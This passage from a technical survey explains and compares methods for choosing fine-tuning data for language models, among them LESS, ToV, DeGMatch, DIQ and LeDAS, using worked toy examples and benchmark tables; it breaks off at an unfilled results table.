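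The correction mattered less than the other parts, such as the warm-up. When Xia and colleagues used the whole pool for the warm-up, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 50.5 on three tests with the correction, 49.7 with plain gradients and 46.0 with random selection. Without a warm-up, selection used gradients from the original model, which had no Adam history, and the average was only 46.2. With the usual warm-up on 5% of the pool, the average was 49.3 using all four checkpoints and 47.8 using one.

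The random matrix in step 3 approximately preserves inner products. For two unrelated gradients, compressing to the usual 8,192 numbers typically shifts the cosine by about 0.011, and compressing to 1,024 shifts it by about 0.031. The smaller size saved storage but lowered the average score by about one point. Even at the larger size, the compressed gradients of all 270,000 candidates needed only 17.7 gigabytes. Computing them took 48 hours on one A100 processor. Afterward, selecting data for a new target took less than a minute.

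Xia and colleagues tested LESS on LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, with MMLU, BBH and TydiQA as the target tests. TydiQA asks questions about short passages in nine languages. LESS beat random selection in all nine combinations of model and test, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat training on the whole pool in five. On TydiQA, LLaMA-2-7B scored 56.2 with LESS, 52.7 with random selection and 54.0 with the whole pool. On MMLU, however, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B scored slightly lower with LESS than with no fine-tuning, though still higher than with random selection.

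The advantage hasn't always carried over to newer models. *TRACE* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pool and the same three tests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average scores are 65.1 with LESS, 65.2 with random selection and 66.0 with no fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-7B, they are 70.0, 69.8 and 69.7, in the same order. LESS was clearly better than random selection only for OLMo-7B, the weakest of the three models (33.5 against 28.8). The LESS scores for Llama and OLMo come from an earlier paper, while He and colleagues ran the random baselines themselves, so small differences between LESS and random selection mean little for those models.

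### Cosine or inner product

The derivation leads to an inner product, but LESS uses a cosine, which divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(G, g) = (G · g) / (‖G‖ · ‖g‖)

The cosine runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and it ignores the size of the gradients. For the invented case, the two measures give:

| Example | Inner product | Change in target loss (r = 0.1) | Cosine |
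|---|---|---|---|
| A, already known | 0.05 | −0.005 | 0.71 |
| B, useful | 0.80 | −0.080 | 0.80 |
| C, hard but sound | 0.90 | −0.090 | 0.60 |
| D, wrong answer | −1.20 | +0.120 | −0.60 |
| E, from an unrelated task | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.00 |

The cosine ranks A above C, although a step on C lowers the target loss 18 times as much. A developer who selects by cosine could choose many examples whose gradients align well with the target but are too small to change the model much.

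The inner product avoids this mistake but favours short answers, which have larger gradients. To explain this, Xia and colleagues suggest a simple model in which each token's gradient is a shared part plus independent noise. Averaging over 400 tokens then leaves a tenth as much noise as averaging over 4, so a short answer's gradient is larger partly because it is noisier. They doubt that the noise is independent, since the words of a text are related.

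When Xia and colleagues replaced the cosine with the inner product, the selected answers averaged 11 to 20 tokens, depending on the target, compared with 105 for random selection. Models trained on the selected examples averaged 45.7, slightly below random selection (46.0) and well below the cosine version (49.3). A few examples with unusually large gradients can also dominate an inner product, a problem that *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) mentions for TracIn.

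So the formula taken directly from the derivation selected worse data than the modified one. The derivation covers one small step on one example, but real training averages gradients over many examples and rescales the result, so a large gradient doesn't produce a proportionally large benefit. Xia and colleagues saw the length problem as a reason to select single tokens instead of whole answers, but thought this would take too much computation for large models.

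### Training on the target set first

The inner product is symmetric, so G · g = g · G. To first order, a step on a candidate therefore lowers the target loss by as much as an equal step on the target set lowers the candidate's loss. In the invented case, a step of 0.1 on the target set moves the parameters by (−0.1, 0). This lowers B's loss by 0.08, raises D's by 0.12 and leaves E's unchanged, the same numbers as before. RHO-Loss uses a similar exchange, derived from Bayes' rule.

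Jain, Sasoglu and Montanari (2026), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, use this symmetry to avoid computing a gradient for each candidate. They train a model on a small random part of the pool. After each epoch, they copy the model, train the copy for one epoch on the target set at a tenth of the learning rate, and measure how much the loss on each remaining candidate has changed. Each candidate's score is its average change over four epochs. Each copy starts from a model that hasn't trained on the target set, so the effect of the target examples can't build up across epochs.

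Short answers again tend to get extreme scores because their average loss varies more. Jain and colleagues therefore sort the candidates into ten groups by length and select equally from each. In their main experiments, they also take only half of the training set from the top of the ranking and choose the other half at random.

The tests of ToV used Llama-3-8B, a pool of 36,864 examples and a target set of 1,024. The data came from Slim Orca and two versions of Alpaca, in five combinations of target and pool. With 8,192 selected examples, ToV reached a lower test loss than random selection in all five combinations and a lower loss than LESS in four. LESS was slightly better when the target was Slim Orca and the pool contained only Alpaca data. ToV took about two hours, half as long as LESS, and needed 1.8 gigabytes of storage, compared with 4.9 for LESS. On a second task, finding people's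 names in text, ToV took 8 minutes, compared with 46 for LESS, and again beat random selection, which LESS did not.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the LESS selections contained only top-scoring examples, with no random half and no sorting by length. The random half helped ToV in three of the five combinations and hurt it in the other two. Also, the results for the instruction data are losses, not grades for the answers.

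One of the three versions of the score departs from the theory. It averages the absolute change in each token's log-probability after training on the target set, so decreases count as much as increases. D would probably rank first by this measure in the invented case, since its loss changes most. This version also beat random selection, which suggests that the size of the change is informative regardless of direction, perhaps about which candidates involve the same skills as the target.

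The symmetry is exact only for a single small step. Over a longer run, later training changes the effect of earlier steps, and not equally in both directions. Jain and colleagues prove that the two effects agree in the long run if training converges to a strict minimum of the loss, a condition they consider unrealistic for fine-tuning. They also prove the same agreement for linear models, which they consider a reasonable approximation of fine-tuning because it changes the parameters only a little.

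### Scores from the last layer

Using only the gradient of the model's last layer also saves compute, because it needs no backward pass. At each position, the model turns the text so far into a vector h, its hidden state. The last layer multiplies h by a matrix to get a raw score for every possible next token. The gradient for this matrix is the product of h and the prediction error.

The inner product of two such gradients splits into two factors. Deng, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *For-Value*, add these up over every pair of one target token k and one candidate token k′:

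score = Σₖ Σₖ′ (eₖ · eₖ′) · (hₖ · hₖ′)

Here e is the prediction error, which is the correct answer (1 for the correct token and 0 for the others) minus the model's probabilities. A pair of tokens adds to the score if their contexts are similar and the model needs the same correction in both.

Suppose there are only three possible tokens. For the candidate, the first token is correct and the model assigns the three tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so the error is (0.8, −0.7, −0.1). For the target, the first token is also correct and the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the error is (0.5, −0.3, −0.2). The inner product of the errors is 0.63, and if that of the hidden states is 2, the pair adds 1.26. If the second token were correct for the target instead, its error would be (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) and the pair would add −1.74, because the candidate would train the model toward the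 wrong token for the target even though the contexts are just as similar.

One forward pass produces all of these quantities, so the model can process many examples at once. Deng and colleagues ran the method on models with up to 72 billion parameters. In one test, the training data contained several types of mathematics problem, and the task was to rank problems of the same type as the target first. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method put 99.8% of them in the right part of the ranking, compared with 59% for a product of full gradients and 15% for a comparison of text embeddings (vectors that represent meaning).

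This test shows that the score tracks the type of problem, but not that training on the top-ranked examples would improve the model. The derivation also assumes hidden states can take any value and leaves out how training on one example changes the lower layers. Because the formula sums over token pairs without dividing by their number, long answers can get scores further from zero, which is the opposite of the length problem in TracIn.

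### Wording and format

A gradient reflects everything about a text that affects the model's predictions, including its layout and phrasing. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, measured how much this changes which examples are selected. They wrote five versions of the same target examples, with small changes in wording or format but not content, and used each version to select 5% of a pool. They compared the selections by Jaccard similarity, the number of examples in both selections divided by the number in either.

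For LESS, the average similarity over five tests was 48% with LLaMA-2-7B and 40% with Qwen3-4B. The lowest value was 13%, for Qwen3-4B with GSM8K as the target, so two selections shared only about 23% of their examples. Two random selections of this size would share 5%. The phrasing of the target examples can therefore change most of the examples a developer trains on.

Their method, CIGA, selects a layer of the model where the gradients are large but change little when the wording changes. The chosen layers were always near the middle of the model. CIGA then combines the ranking by gradient similarity in that layer with a ranking by text embeddings. This raised the average similarity to 58% and 49%, and nearly all of the gain came from choosing the layer. But with Qwen3-4B and TydiQA, the similarity fell from 63% to 50%.

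More stable selections aren't necessarily better. A score that ignored the target set would give the same selection every time, and two very different selections can be equally good for training. Models trained on CIGA's selections beat those trained on random selections by an average of 2.1 points for LLaMA-2-7B and 1.0 for Qwen3-4B. For Qwen3-4B, Gu and colleagues don't report a statistically significant lead for CIGA over LESS. The developer may also want a particular format, for example when a test accepts only a single letter as the answer.

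### Directions that all gradients share

Long worked solutions cause a related problem. In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found that 50 directions accounted for 87% to 89% of the variance in the gradients of candidate solutions to mathematics problems. These directions were much the same whichever target was used to choose the candidates, so they mostly reflect what long solutions have in common.

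A large component shared by all the gradients makes their cosines hard to tell apart. For example, if the target gradient is (10, 1, 0) and two candidates have gradients (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), their cosines with the target are 1.00 and 0.99. Without the shared first entry, the cosines are 1 and 0. The same effect may explain why none of the 270,000 candidates in LESS had a negative similarity with the MMLU target.

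To test whether the shared directions hide the target, Lee and colleagues ranked candidates using target examples from five mathematics tests, then tried to tell from each ranking which test had produced it. They were right 56% of the time when they used only the 50 main directions, and 71% of the time when they removed those directions and the average gradient. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

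Their selection method first uses text embeddings to keep three times as many candidates as it needs, choosing those whose problems most resemble the target problems. It then removes the shared directions and multiplies two numbers for each candidate: its average cosine with the closest target gradients, and the size of the part of its gradient that lies in directions the target gradients cover. In the invented case, without removing shared directions, the product is 0.64 for B, 0.54 for C and 0.04 for A, which corrects the cosine's ranking of A above C.

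Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 10,000 of 93,000 solutions and averaged its accuracy over eight mathematics tests:

| Selection | Training text (million tokens) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 60 | 55.0 |
| LESS | 71 | 57.0 |
| Hidden-state similarity (RDS+) | 85 | 58.2 |
| Longest solutions | 142 | 58.7 |
| DeGMatch | 87 | 60.7 |

Choosing the longest solutions, without looking at the target, worked better than LESS. The amount of text is therefore a serious confounder, and DeGMatch's training sets had 44% more text than the random ones. The fairest comparison is with RDS+, which compares the model's hidden states and selected almost the same amount of text as DeGMatch. DeGMatch scored 2.5 points higher, so its gradients probably provide useful information beyond length and topic.

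### Whether influential examples have the expected content

High scores would be more convincing if the top-ranked examples contained what the model had to learn. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this by retraining in *Under the Influence*. They removed every training sentence with a given property, such as the correct use of reflexive pronouns ("the boy hurt himself"). They trained one model on all the data and another on what remained, and kept the test sentences that only the first model got right. The first model must have learned to get these right largely from the removed sentences, so a good influence score should rank the removed sentences near the top.

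They compared three scores. One is the cosine between compressed gradients, much like LESS with a single checkpoint and no Adam correction. The other two, TrackStar and K-FAC, approximate the classical influence function:

influence(z, z′) = ∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

Here H is the curvature of the training loss. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the loss curves steeply. TrackStar estimates H from the gradients, so, like DeGMatch, it gives less weight to directions that many gradients share.

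The removed sentences usually scored higher than the others, but the results varied widely between properties. For sentences such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked examples had the property. For the order of words in questions, and for words like "anymore" that need a negation, the best of the three scores reached 51%. It reached only 30% for reflexive pronouns and at most 35% for facts about the world. The plain gradient cosine was consistently the weakest score.

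BM25, a standard search method that matches words and gives rare ones more weight, found the reflexive pronouns perfectly. It equalled the best influence score on questions and did worse on everything else.

Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help the model despite having no reflexive pronoun. The results for facts are harder to defend. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top examples mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and only 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a full verb, such as a place and a date, made up 22% (the categories overlap). Sindlinger and colleagues blame the cosine for these fragments, because dividing by the gradient's length gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. So the cosine can bring back the preference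 for short answers that LESS adopted it to avoid.

These figures also come from an easier task than data selection. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked examples by their influence on a correct sentence minus their influence on an almost identical wrong one, which cancels out everything the two sentences share. Without this subtraction, the ranking didn't work well for reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore". LESS and ToV use only correct answers, so their scores are also affected by what the target examples share with wrong answers, such as topic and style.

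This test used small models trained from scratch on at most 5.6 billion tokens, with only one random seed, so fine-tuned models may behave differently. The ground truth for facts is also weak. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by less than four points, so the models had learned many of the facts in some other way.

### Alignment and topical similarity

An example can be about the same subject as the target and still push the model the wrong way. If D is a wrong answer to a question on the target's topic, ranking by text similarity would put it near the top, even though its gradient has a cosine of −0.60 with the target gradient. An example on a different subject can help if it uses the same skill.

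Xia and colleagues found a case of this when they looked for examples similar to a Bengali question about a short passage. BM25 and a comparison of hidden states both picked other Bengali texts, one with missing words to fill in and the other about detecting hate speech. LESS picked an English question about a passage. TRACE, a method from He and colleagues, takes one training step on the target set and looks for candidates whose internal activations change in the same way as the target's. They describe a similar case with a Russian question, where comparing hidden states picked a Russian counting riddle and TRACE picked a Spanish question about a passage.

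These examples are persuasive but few, and the overall results are mixed. With LLaMA-2-7B, LESS beat both text-based methods on all three tests. In the later comparison by He and colleagues, BM25 averaged 66.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, about one point more than LESS, and hidden-state similarity also beat LESS for long mathematical solutions. Gu and colleagues also found that embeddings did well on GSM8K, whose word problems closely resemble each other. Topical similarity takes far less compute, so it makes sense to try it before computing gradients. But it cannot reject wrong answers on the right topic, which is a problem when the pool contains many of them.

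### Small and skewed target sets

Every score in this section depends on the target gradient, and an estimate from only a few examples may be poor. Suppose the true target gradient is (1, 0), but the only target example has a gradient of (1, 1) because of its unusual wording. The cosine then rises from 0 to 0.71 for E and from −0.60 to 0.14 for D, so D, the wrong answer, looks slightly helpful. If the error is random, averaging over 25 examples cuts it to about a fifth. The estimate becomes roughly (1, 0.2), and D's cosine falls to −0.43.

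Averaging over many target examples doesn't help if they are all skewed in the same way. If they all come from one source, with the same format and level of difficulty, the scores will favour candidates that share those features. The rewording experiments by Gu and colleagues show that even a harmless difference of this kind can strongly change a selection.

A target set can also be unbalanced. If 90 of its examples are about algebra and 10 about geometry, algebra dominates the average gradient. LESS avoids this by scoring each candidate against each subtask separately and keeping the highest score, but this requires the developer to have labelled the subtasks. Keeping only the highest score ignores any harm to the other subtasks. For example, a candidate that scores 0.9 on algebra and −0.5 on geometry ranks above one that scores 0.8 on both.

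Despite these risks, LESS improved results on TydiQA with only nine target examples. Training directly on those nine was far less reliable: it raised LLaMA-2-7B from 46.4 to 52.8, about the same as random selection, but lowered LLaMA-2-13B from 53.1 to 50.8 and Mistral-7B from 49.6 to 45.4. The experiment with answers about sport suggested that direct training becomes a serious alternative with a thousand or more target examples.

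Even with a large and balanced target set, alignment scores are based on loss, which is not quite what developers care about. Xia and colleagues found that lower loss on the target examples didn't always come with higher accuracy, especially when the model had to write long answers. A candidate can lower the target loss by helping the model imitate the style of the target answers without making it more likely to answer correctly.

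## Comparing the scores and combining them

Most papers test a score on their own choice of models, data and benchmarks, which makes the scores hard to compare. LESS, for instance, clearly beat random selection in its first tests but not with some newer models. A fairer test runs several methods on the same model and pool, with the same training settings.

### Several methods under one setup

In *DataFlex*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a training framework for such tests. In their main test, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA on a pool of 100,000 examples from OpenHermes-2.5, a general instruction collection. They evaluated both models on MMLU and took the target set from its validation questions.

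Four methods used the current model to pick new training examples every 50 steps. One was LESS, adapted to recompute its gradients during training. Another was NICE, which also uses gradients but can target measures other than loss. The other two ranked examples, one by loss and the other by change in loss. Loss reweighting kept every example and gave more weight to those with a higher loss. TSDS and NEAR used text embeddings to select examples before training. The table shows final accuracy in per cent.

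| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| LESS | 45.2 | 45.0 |
| Loss reweighting | 42.9 | 45.3 |
| TSDS | 42.9 | 34.5 |
| NEAR | 41.9 | 34.4 |
| NICE | 41.8 | 42.8 |
| Change in loss | 41.2 | 43.4 |
| Loss | 40.0 | 42.9 |
| Random selection | 39.3 | 43.1 |
| Full pool | 39.4 | 31.9 |

Liang and colleagues emphasise the best methods' lead over training on the full pool, which is 5.8 points for Mistral and 13.4 for Llama. But on Llama, random selection also beat the full pool, by 11.2 points. A random sample contains nothing that the full pool lacks, so most of that gap probably comes from something other than the choice of examples, such as the length of the runs or the learning-rate schedule. The best methods beat random selection by 5.9 points on Mistral and only 2.2 on Llama. Ranking by loss gained 0.7 points on one model and lost 0.2 on the other.

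The comparison favours methods that use a target set, because the target questions came from the same exam as the test. The ranking changed on other tests. With Mistral, LESS beat random selection on a set of hard science questions (57.8% against 55.0%) but did worse on the mathematics test MATH500 (12.2% against 15.8%). NEAR raised accuracy on GSM8K from 11.8% to 27.3%, while no other method got above 12.8%.

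The ranking also depended on the model. TSDS did badly on Llama-3.2-3B, but on Qwen3-14B it scored 72.1% on MMLU, compared with 69.5% for random selection and 72.2% for loss reweighting. On the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, LESS, TSDS, loss reweighting and change in loss all scored between 72.4% and 72.7%, up from 70.2% before training.

All these results come from single runs with one random seed, and they also depend on implementation details. Liang and colleagues compared their version of LESS with the original on Llama-2-7B. With 5% of the pool, their version scored 38.4% and the original 34.9%. With 50% of the pool, the original scored higher, at 41.6% against 40.9%. The 3.5-point gap at 5% is larger than the lead of LESS over random selection on Llama-3.2-3B.

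### Signals and selection rules

Comparing whole methods doesn't show which part of a method is responsible for its results. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2025) splits each method into a representation, the numbers that stand for each example, and a rule for selecting examples based on those numbers. LESS represents examples by their gradients and selects those closest to the target. S2L represents them by their loss curves and selects a varied sample.

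The researchers argue that the distance between two examples in a good representation should meet three criteria:

- It reflects how close each example is to the decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to the other.
- It depends on the examples' labels as well as their content.
- It separates important examples, such as those near the boundary, more finely than the rest.

They checked these criteria for a classifier with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Let h be the hidden state of an example and p the probability the model gives to the correct label. Then, for the last layer:

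loss = −log p

gradient = −(1 − p) · y · h

Suppose two comments have the same hidden state but opposite labels, and the model gives each correct label a probability of 0.5. Both losses are 0.69, but the gradients point in opposite directions. Only the gradients show that training on one comment would undo training on the other.

Losses and gradients also differ on the third criterion. Distances between losses are most sensitive for the examples with the lowest p, which include those with wrong labels. For gradients, the researchers derive a bound on this sensitivity that typically peaks near the boundary. With their example settings, it peaks at p = 0.4, where the model is only just wrong. Hidden states are equally sensitive everywhere. So gradients meet all three criteria, at least for the last layer of a simple classifier.

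To test the theory, Du and colleagues trained more than 1,200 models on three tasks: spotting hateful comments, WinoGrande, and summarising dialogues. They combined three selection rules with three representations and measured how much the selections overlapped when each contained 30% of the data. Two random selections of this size would share 30% of their examples.

On the hateful comments, a rule for choosing difficult examples and a rule for choosing relevant ones shared 79% of their selections when both used gradients. The difficulty rule's selections from gradients and from hidden states overlapped by only 26%. The researchers conclude that the representation matters more than the rule. But the difficulty rule's selections from gradients and from losses overlapped by 75%, well above the 46% overlap between the difficulty rule and a diversity rule when both used gradients. The conclusion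 seems to hold mainly for hidden states, which give very different selections from gradients and losses.

Two rules for selecting difficult examples can also pick mostly different ones. One rule picks the examples on which the model is least confident, and another picks those whose hidden states lie farthest from the centre of their cluster. Their selections overlapped by 32%, hardly more than chance. On artificial data, the second rule mostly picked examples that the model classified correctly by a wide margin, which would normally count as easy.

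When the researchers trained models on the selected examples, no selection rule was always best, and random selection often beat methods used outside the setting they were designed for. Gradient methods were competitive on most tasks, as the theory predicts. Methods that used hidden states did no better than random selection, even when the hidden states came from a fine-tuned model.

LESS selected very few of the hateful comments, which made up only 10% of the dataset, until the budget reached 90% of the data. Examples with the same label tend to have similar gradients, so the harmless majority dominated the target gradient. LESS did well once the researchers made it keep the original proportion of labels. It also did better than the other methods when the test comments came from a different source than the training data. All these experiments used small models, each trained for a single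 task, so the results may not carry over to instruction tuning.

### Multiplying and adding scores

In the invented case, each score on its own favours an example that a developer would rather leave out. Relative drop ranks E, from an unrelated task, level with B. Mean loss puts D, the wrong answer, first. Cosine similarity puts A, which the model already knows, second. Multiplying the three numbers, with negative cosines set to zero, corrects all three mistakes:

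| Example | Relative drop | Mean loss | Positive cosine | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, already known | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| B, useful | 0.75 | 1.15 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| C, hard but sound | 0.30 | 2.65 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| D, wrong answer | 0.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| E, from an unrelated task | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The order of B and C depends on how the scores are defined, though. Replacing the cosine with the inner product gives C 0.72 and B 0.69. Replacing the mean loss with the corresponding perplexity gives C 2.55 and B 1.90. Perplexity ranks examples in the same order as loss, but it widens the differences between hard examples, so C's difficulty counts for more in the product. Multiplying one of the scores by a positive constant would not change the order.

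The scores also depend on when they are computed. At checkpoint 1, C's loss has fallen by only 3%, and the products are 0.46 for B and 0.06 for C. A developer who scored the examples at that point would probably discard C.

The scores need a common scale before they can be added. A common choice is min–max scaling, which sets the lowest value in the pool to 0 and the highest to 1. With equal weights, the sums are 2.34 for B, 2.03 for C, 1.33 for E, 1.08 for A and 1.00 for D. E now comes third because its large drop in loss makes up for having no effect on the target. Doubling the weight on mean loss changes the order, with C passing B and D rising to third. Min–max scaling also depends on the most extreme examples, so one garbled text with a loss of 10 would push the scaled difficulty scores of all the others towards 0.

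Multiplying the scores avoids this kind of trade-off, because an example that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall. A zero on D should rule an example out, but a cosine near zero may be an error caused by a small target set, and multiplying would then discard a good example.

Some products also reduce to simpler scores. The relative drop multiplied by the starting loss is the plain drop in loss, which Zhou and colleagues abandoned because it favoured short answers. The cosine multiplied by the example's gradient size is the inner product, apart from a factor that is the same for every example. LESS avoids the inner product for a similar reason. Multiplying another score by a measure of challenge can therefore bring back the bias towards short answers that its developers had removed.

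### Challenge with alignment

*Towards Efficient Medical Reasoning with Minimal Fine-Tuning Data* (Zhuang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) sorts examples into four groups instead of choosing a formula to combine the scores. A text classifier rates the difficulty of each medical question from 1 to 5. The influence of each example is the inner product of its gradient with the average gradient of a target set, both measured on the model before fine-tuning. The target set contains 20 questions from each of nine medical tests.

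Difficulty-Influence Quadrant (DIQ) splits the examples into easy and hard at a chosen rating, and into low and high influence at the median. It takes hard examples with high influence first, then easy ones with high influence, then hard ones with low influence. Within each group, it starts with the examples that have the highest influence.

To see whether both scores matter, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a small sample from each group, equal to 1% of FineMed, a dataset of about 17,000 examples. The average accuracies on the nine tests were:

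| | Low influence (%) | High influence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 49.0 | 53.5 |
| Hard | 52.5 | 56.1 |

High influence added 4.5 points for easy examples and 3.5 for hard ones. Difficulty added 3.5 points when influence was low and 2.6 when it was high. Both scores were useful, but their combined effect was no greater than the sum of their separate effects.

In the main tests, Zhuang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged accuracy over five runs. With 1% of Huatuo, a set of about 19,000 medical examples, DIQ reached 42.8%, compared with 40.5% for LESS, 39.4% for random selection and 43.4% for the full dataset. With 1% of FineMed, DIQ reached 41.5%, compared with 38.6% for the full dataset. But the full dataset was a weak baseline, because the model had scored slightly higher, 38.8%, before any fine-tuning. With 10% of FineMed, DIQ's accuracy fell to 39.4%.

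Selecting 1% of Huatuo by reasoning difficulty alone gave 41.9%, and selecting by influence alone gave 41.6%. Combining the two scores added 0.9 points to the better result, and the gain was the same with 10% of the data. Enlarging the target set from 90 to 450 questions added 1.9 points, so a developer with effort to spare might do better to collect more target examples than to add a second score.

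DIQ's difficulty rating doesn't depend on the model being trained, which may be a weakness. *3DS* (2024), also about medical data, compares ratings by the target model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, with ratings by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Selecting examples by the target model's own ratings gave consistently better results. In the same experiment, training on the hardest examples did worse than training on easy or medium ones. This seems to contradict DIQ, but fewer than 2% of the questions in FineMed scored 4 or 5 for reasoning or overall difficulty. The test of the four groups set the cut-off at 3, so most of its "hard" examples were of medium difficulty.

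A second way to combine challenge and alignment is to decide the order of training instead of discarding data. Curriculum learning usually presents examples from easy to hard. Jiang, Han and colleagues, in *Difficulty Is Not Enough*, a paper for the AAAI conference in 2026, object that this starts with material a pretrained model already knows and ends with examples that may simply be wrong. They rank examples by the effort needed for each unit of benefit:

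difficulty = W(K + x, K)

utility = W(K, T) − W(K + x, T)

score = difficulty / utility

K and T are clouds of text embeddings that represent what the model knows and the target, respectively. K + x is K pulled slightly towards example x. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one cloud have to move, on average, to form the other. An example is difficult if it moves K a long way and useful if it moves K closer to T. Training starts with the examples that have low scores.

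An example with a difficulty of 0.2 and a utility of 0.1 scores 2. At the same difficulty, an example with a utility of only 0.02 scores 10 and comes much later. But an example that moves K away from the target, with a utility of −0.1, scores −2 and would come first. The fast version, developed for large datasets, takes absolute values, so it gives that example a 2, the same score as the useful one. Neither version uses the example's gradient or loss curve, so an example with a wrong answer could get a good score if it is on the right topic.

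Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with mathematics data. Across seven tests, the model averaged 55.2% with the method, compared with 53.8% when trained in random order, 52.8% when trained in order of perplexity and 54.7% without fine-tuning. A third of the lead over random order comes from one extra problem solved on AIME24, which has only 30 problems. Ordering by difficulty alone did worse than random order, which supports the objection to ordinary curricula.

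The method also loosens the order by sampling from a window that gradually widens. In a separate test that continued a model's pretraining on mathematical text, random order gave an early validation loss of 1.489. The new score lowered it to 1.474 with strict ordering and 1.463 with the best window, so the score alone accounts for a little over half the total reduction. Strict ordering by perplexity gave 1.506, but the two scores also measure difficulty differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from utility.

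### Learnability with alignment

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Data Efficacy for Language Model Training*, combine learnability with a measure of alignment that they call quality, as does LearnAlign, a method for reinforcement learning. They define learnability by how the size of an example's gradient changes from one step to the next:

learnability = Σₜ ‖gₜ‖ / ‖gₜ₊₁‖

quality = Σₜ cos(λₜ₊₁, gₜ)

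Here gₜ is the example's gradient at step t, and λ is a target vector. The method computes λ backwards from the end of training, adding up the gradients of the target loss and adjusting for curvature. Unlike the target gradient in LESS, λ therefore reflects how a change at one step affects the rest of the run.

Multiplying the two terms at each step cancels the current gradient size. The combined score also restores the length of λ, which gives:

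score = Σₜ (λₜ₊₁ · gₜ) / ‖gₜ₊₁‖

Suppose λ is (1, 0) and B's gradient shrinks from 1.0 to 0.5 in one step. Its inner product with λ is 0.8, so it scores 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. D has an inner product of −1.2 and a gradient that stays at 2.0, so it scores −0.6. Both scores are correct. But if A's gradient shrinks from 0.07 to 0.06 and C's shrinks from 1.5 to 1.45, A scores 0.83 and C only 0.62. The formula doesn't account for how much there was to learn, which a measure of challenge would add.

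Learnability is also flawed because swings in gradient size raise the score, even if the gradient ends where it started. Dai and colleagues expect noisy examples with unstable gradients to score low, but gradient sizes of 1, 2 and 1 give ratios of 0.5 and 2, for a total of 2.5. An example whose gradient shrinks steadily from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64 also scores 2.5, and one with a constant gradient scores 2.

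The full method, DELT, can use the score to select data and to order it. After sorting the examples, it makes several passes through them, taking a different part each time. With twelve examples and three passes, it would train on examples 1, 4, 7 and 10, then 2, 5, 8 and 11, then the rest. Of the combinations Dai and colleagues tried, this score with this ordering improved results the most. However, the general experiments tested pretraining on web text, where a model usually sees each text only once.

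### Challenge with learnability

Gan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sample Hardness*, use only losses. Their method, LeDAS, follows the loss of every example and selects a new part of the dataset in each round of training. To reduce noise, it smooths each example's loss, and the change in its loss since the last round:

smoothed value = β · previous smoothed value + (1 − β) · new value

It then computes three numbers:

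- Hardness is the smoothed loss.
- Progress is the smoothed change in loss with its sign reversed, so it is positive when the loss is falling.
- Deterioration is the smoothed change in loss when the loss is rising, and zero otherwise.

LeDAS puts each number on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds them up with weights. For the invented case at checkpoint 3, with β = 0.5, the first smoothed change set to zero and equal weights, this gives:

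| Example | Hardness | Progress | Deterioration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, already known | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.01 |
| B, useful | 0.86 | 0.363 | 0 | 0.41 |
| C, hard but sound | 2.44 | 0.338 | 0 | 0.58 |
| D, wrong answer | 2.99 | −0.006 | 0.006 | 0.67 |
| E, from an unrelated task | 0.83 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.38 |

D ranks first even though its loss has barely changed. It is the only example with any deterioration, so min–max scaling turns its 0.006 into 1. In a large dataset, some other example would have deteriorated more, so D's scaled value would be smaller, but D would still get the highest hardness score.

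The weights don't stay equal, because LeDAS learns them during training. A small neural network takes the average hidden state of the training examples and proposes a range of weights, from which the method draws one set at random. After a round of training with those weights, it computes a reward:

reward = (training loss before − training loss after) / training loss before

If the loss on the full training set falls from 1.00 to 0.95, the reward is 0.05. The network then adjusts so that weights with above-average rewards become more likely. In one image test, the weights started roughly equal, then shifted away from hardness and towards progress and deterioration.

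Finally, LeDAS multiplies each score by a bonus for examples it hasn't selected recently:

bonus = 1 + λ(1 − e^(−ν/τ))

Here ν is the number of rounds since the last selection, λ sets the maximum bonus and τ sets how quickly it grows. This λ is unrelated to the target vector in DELT. With λ = 0.5 and τ = 5, an example that has waited five rounds gets a bonus of 1.32. The bonus brings back examples that haven't been selected recently, which helps coverage over the whole run.

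LeDAS's weakness for targeted fine-tuning is its reward, which depends only on the loss on the training set and not on a separate target. LeDAS therefore rewards learning E as much as learning B, and it also rewards memorising D. For image datasets with wrong labels, the researchers add a score for how well each image matches its label, which provides information that the losses don't contain.

Gan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on Nemotron-Math, a mathematical reasoning dataset, using 50% of the data in each round. The table compares this method with ordinary training on the full dataset.

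| Test | Full dataset (%) | LeDAS (%) |
|---|---|---|
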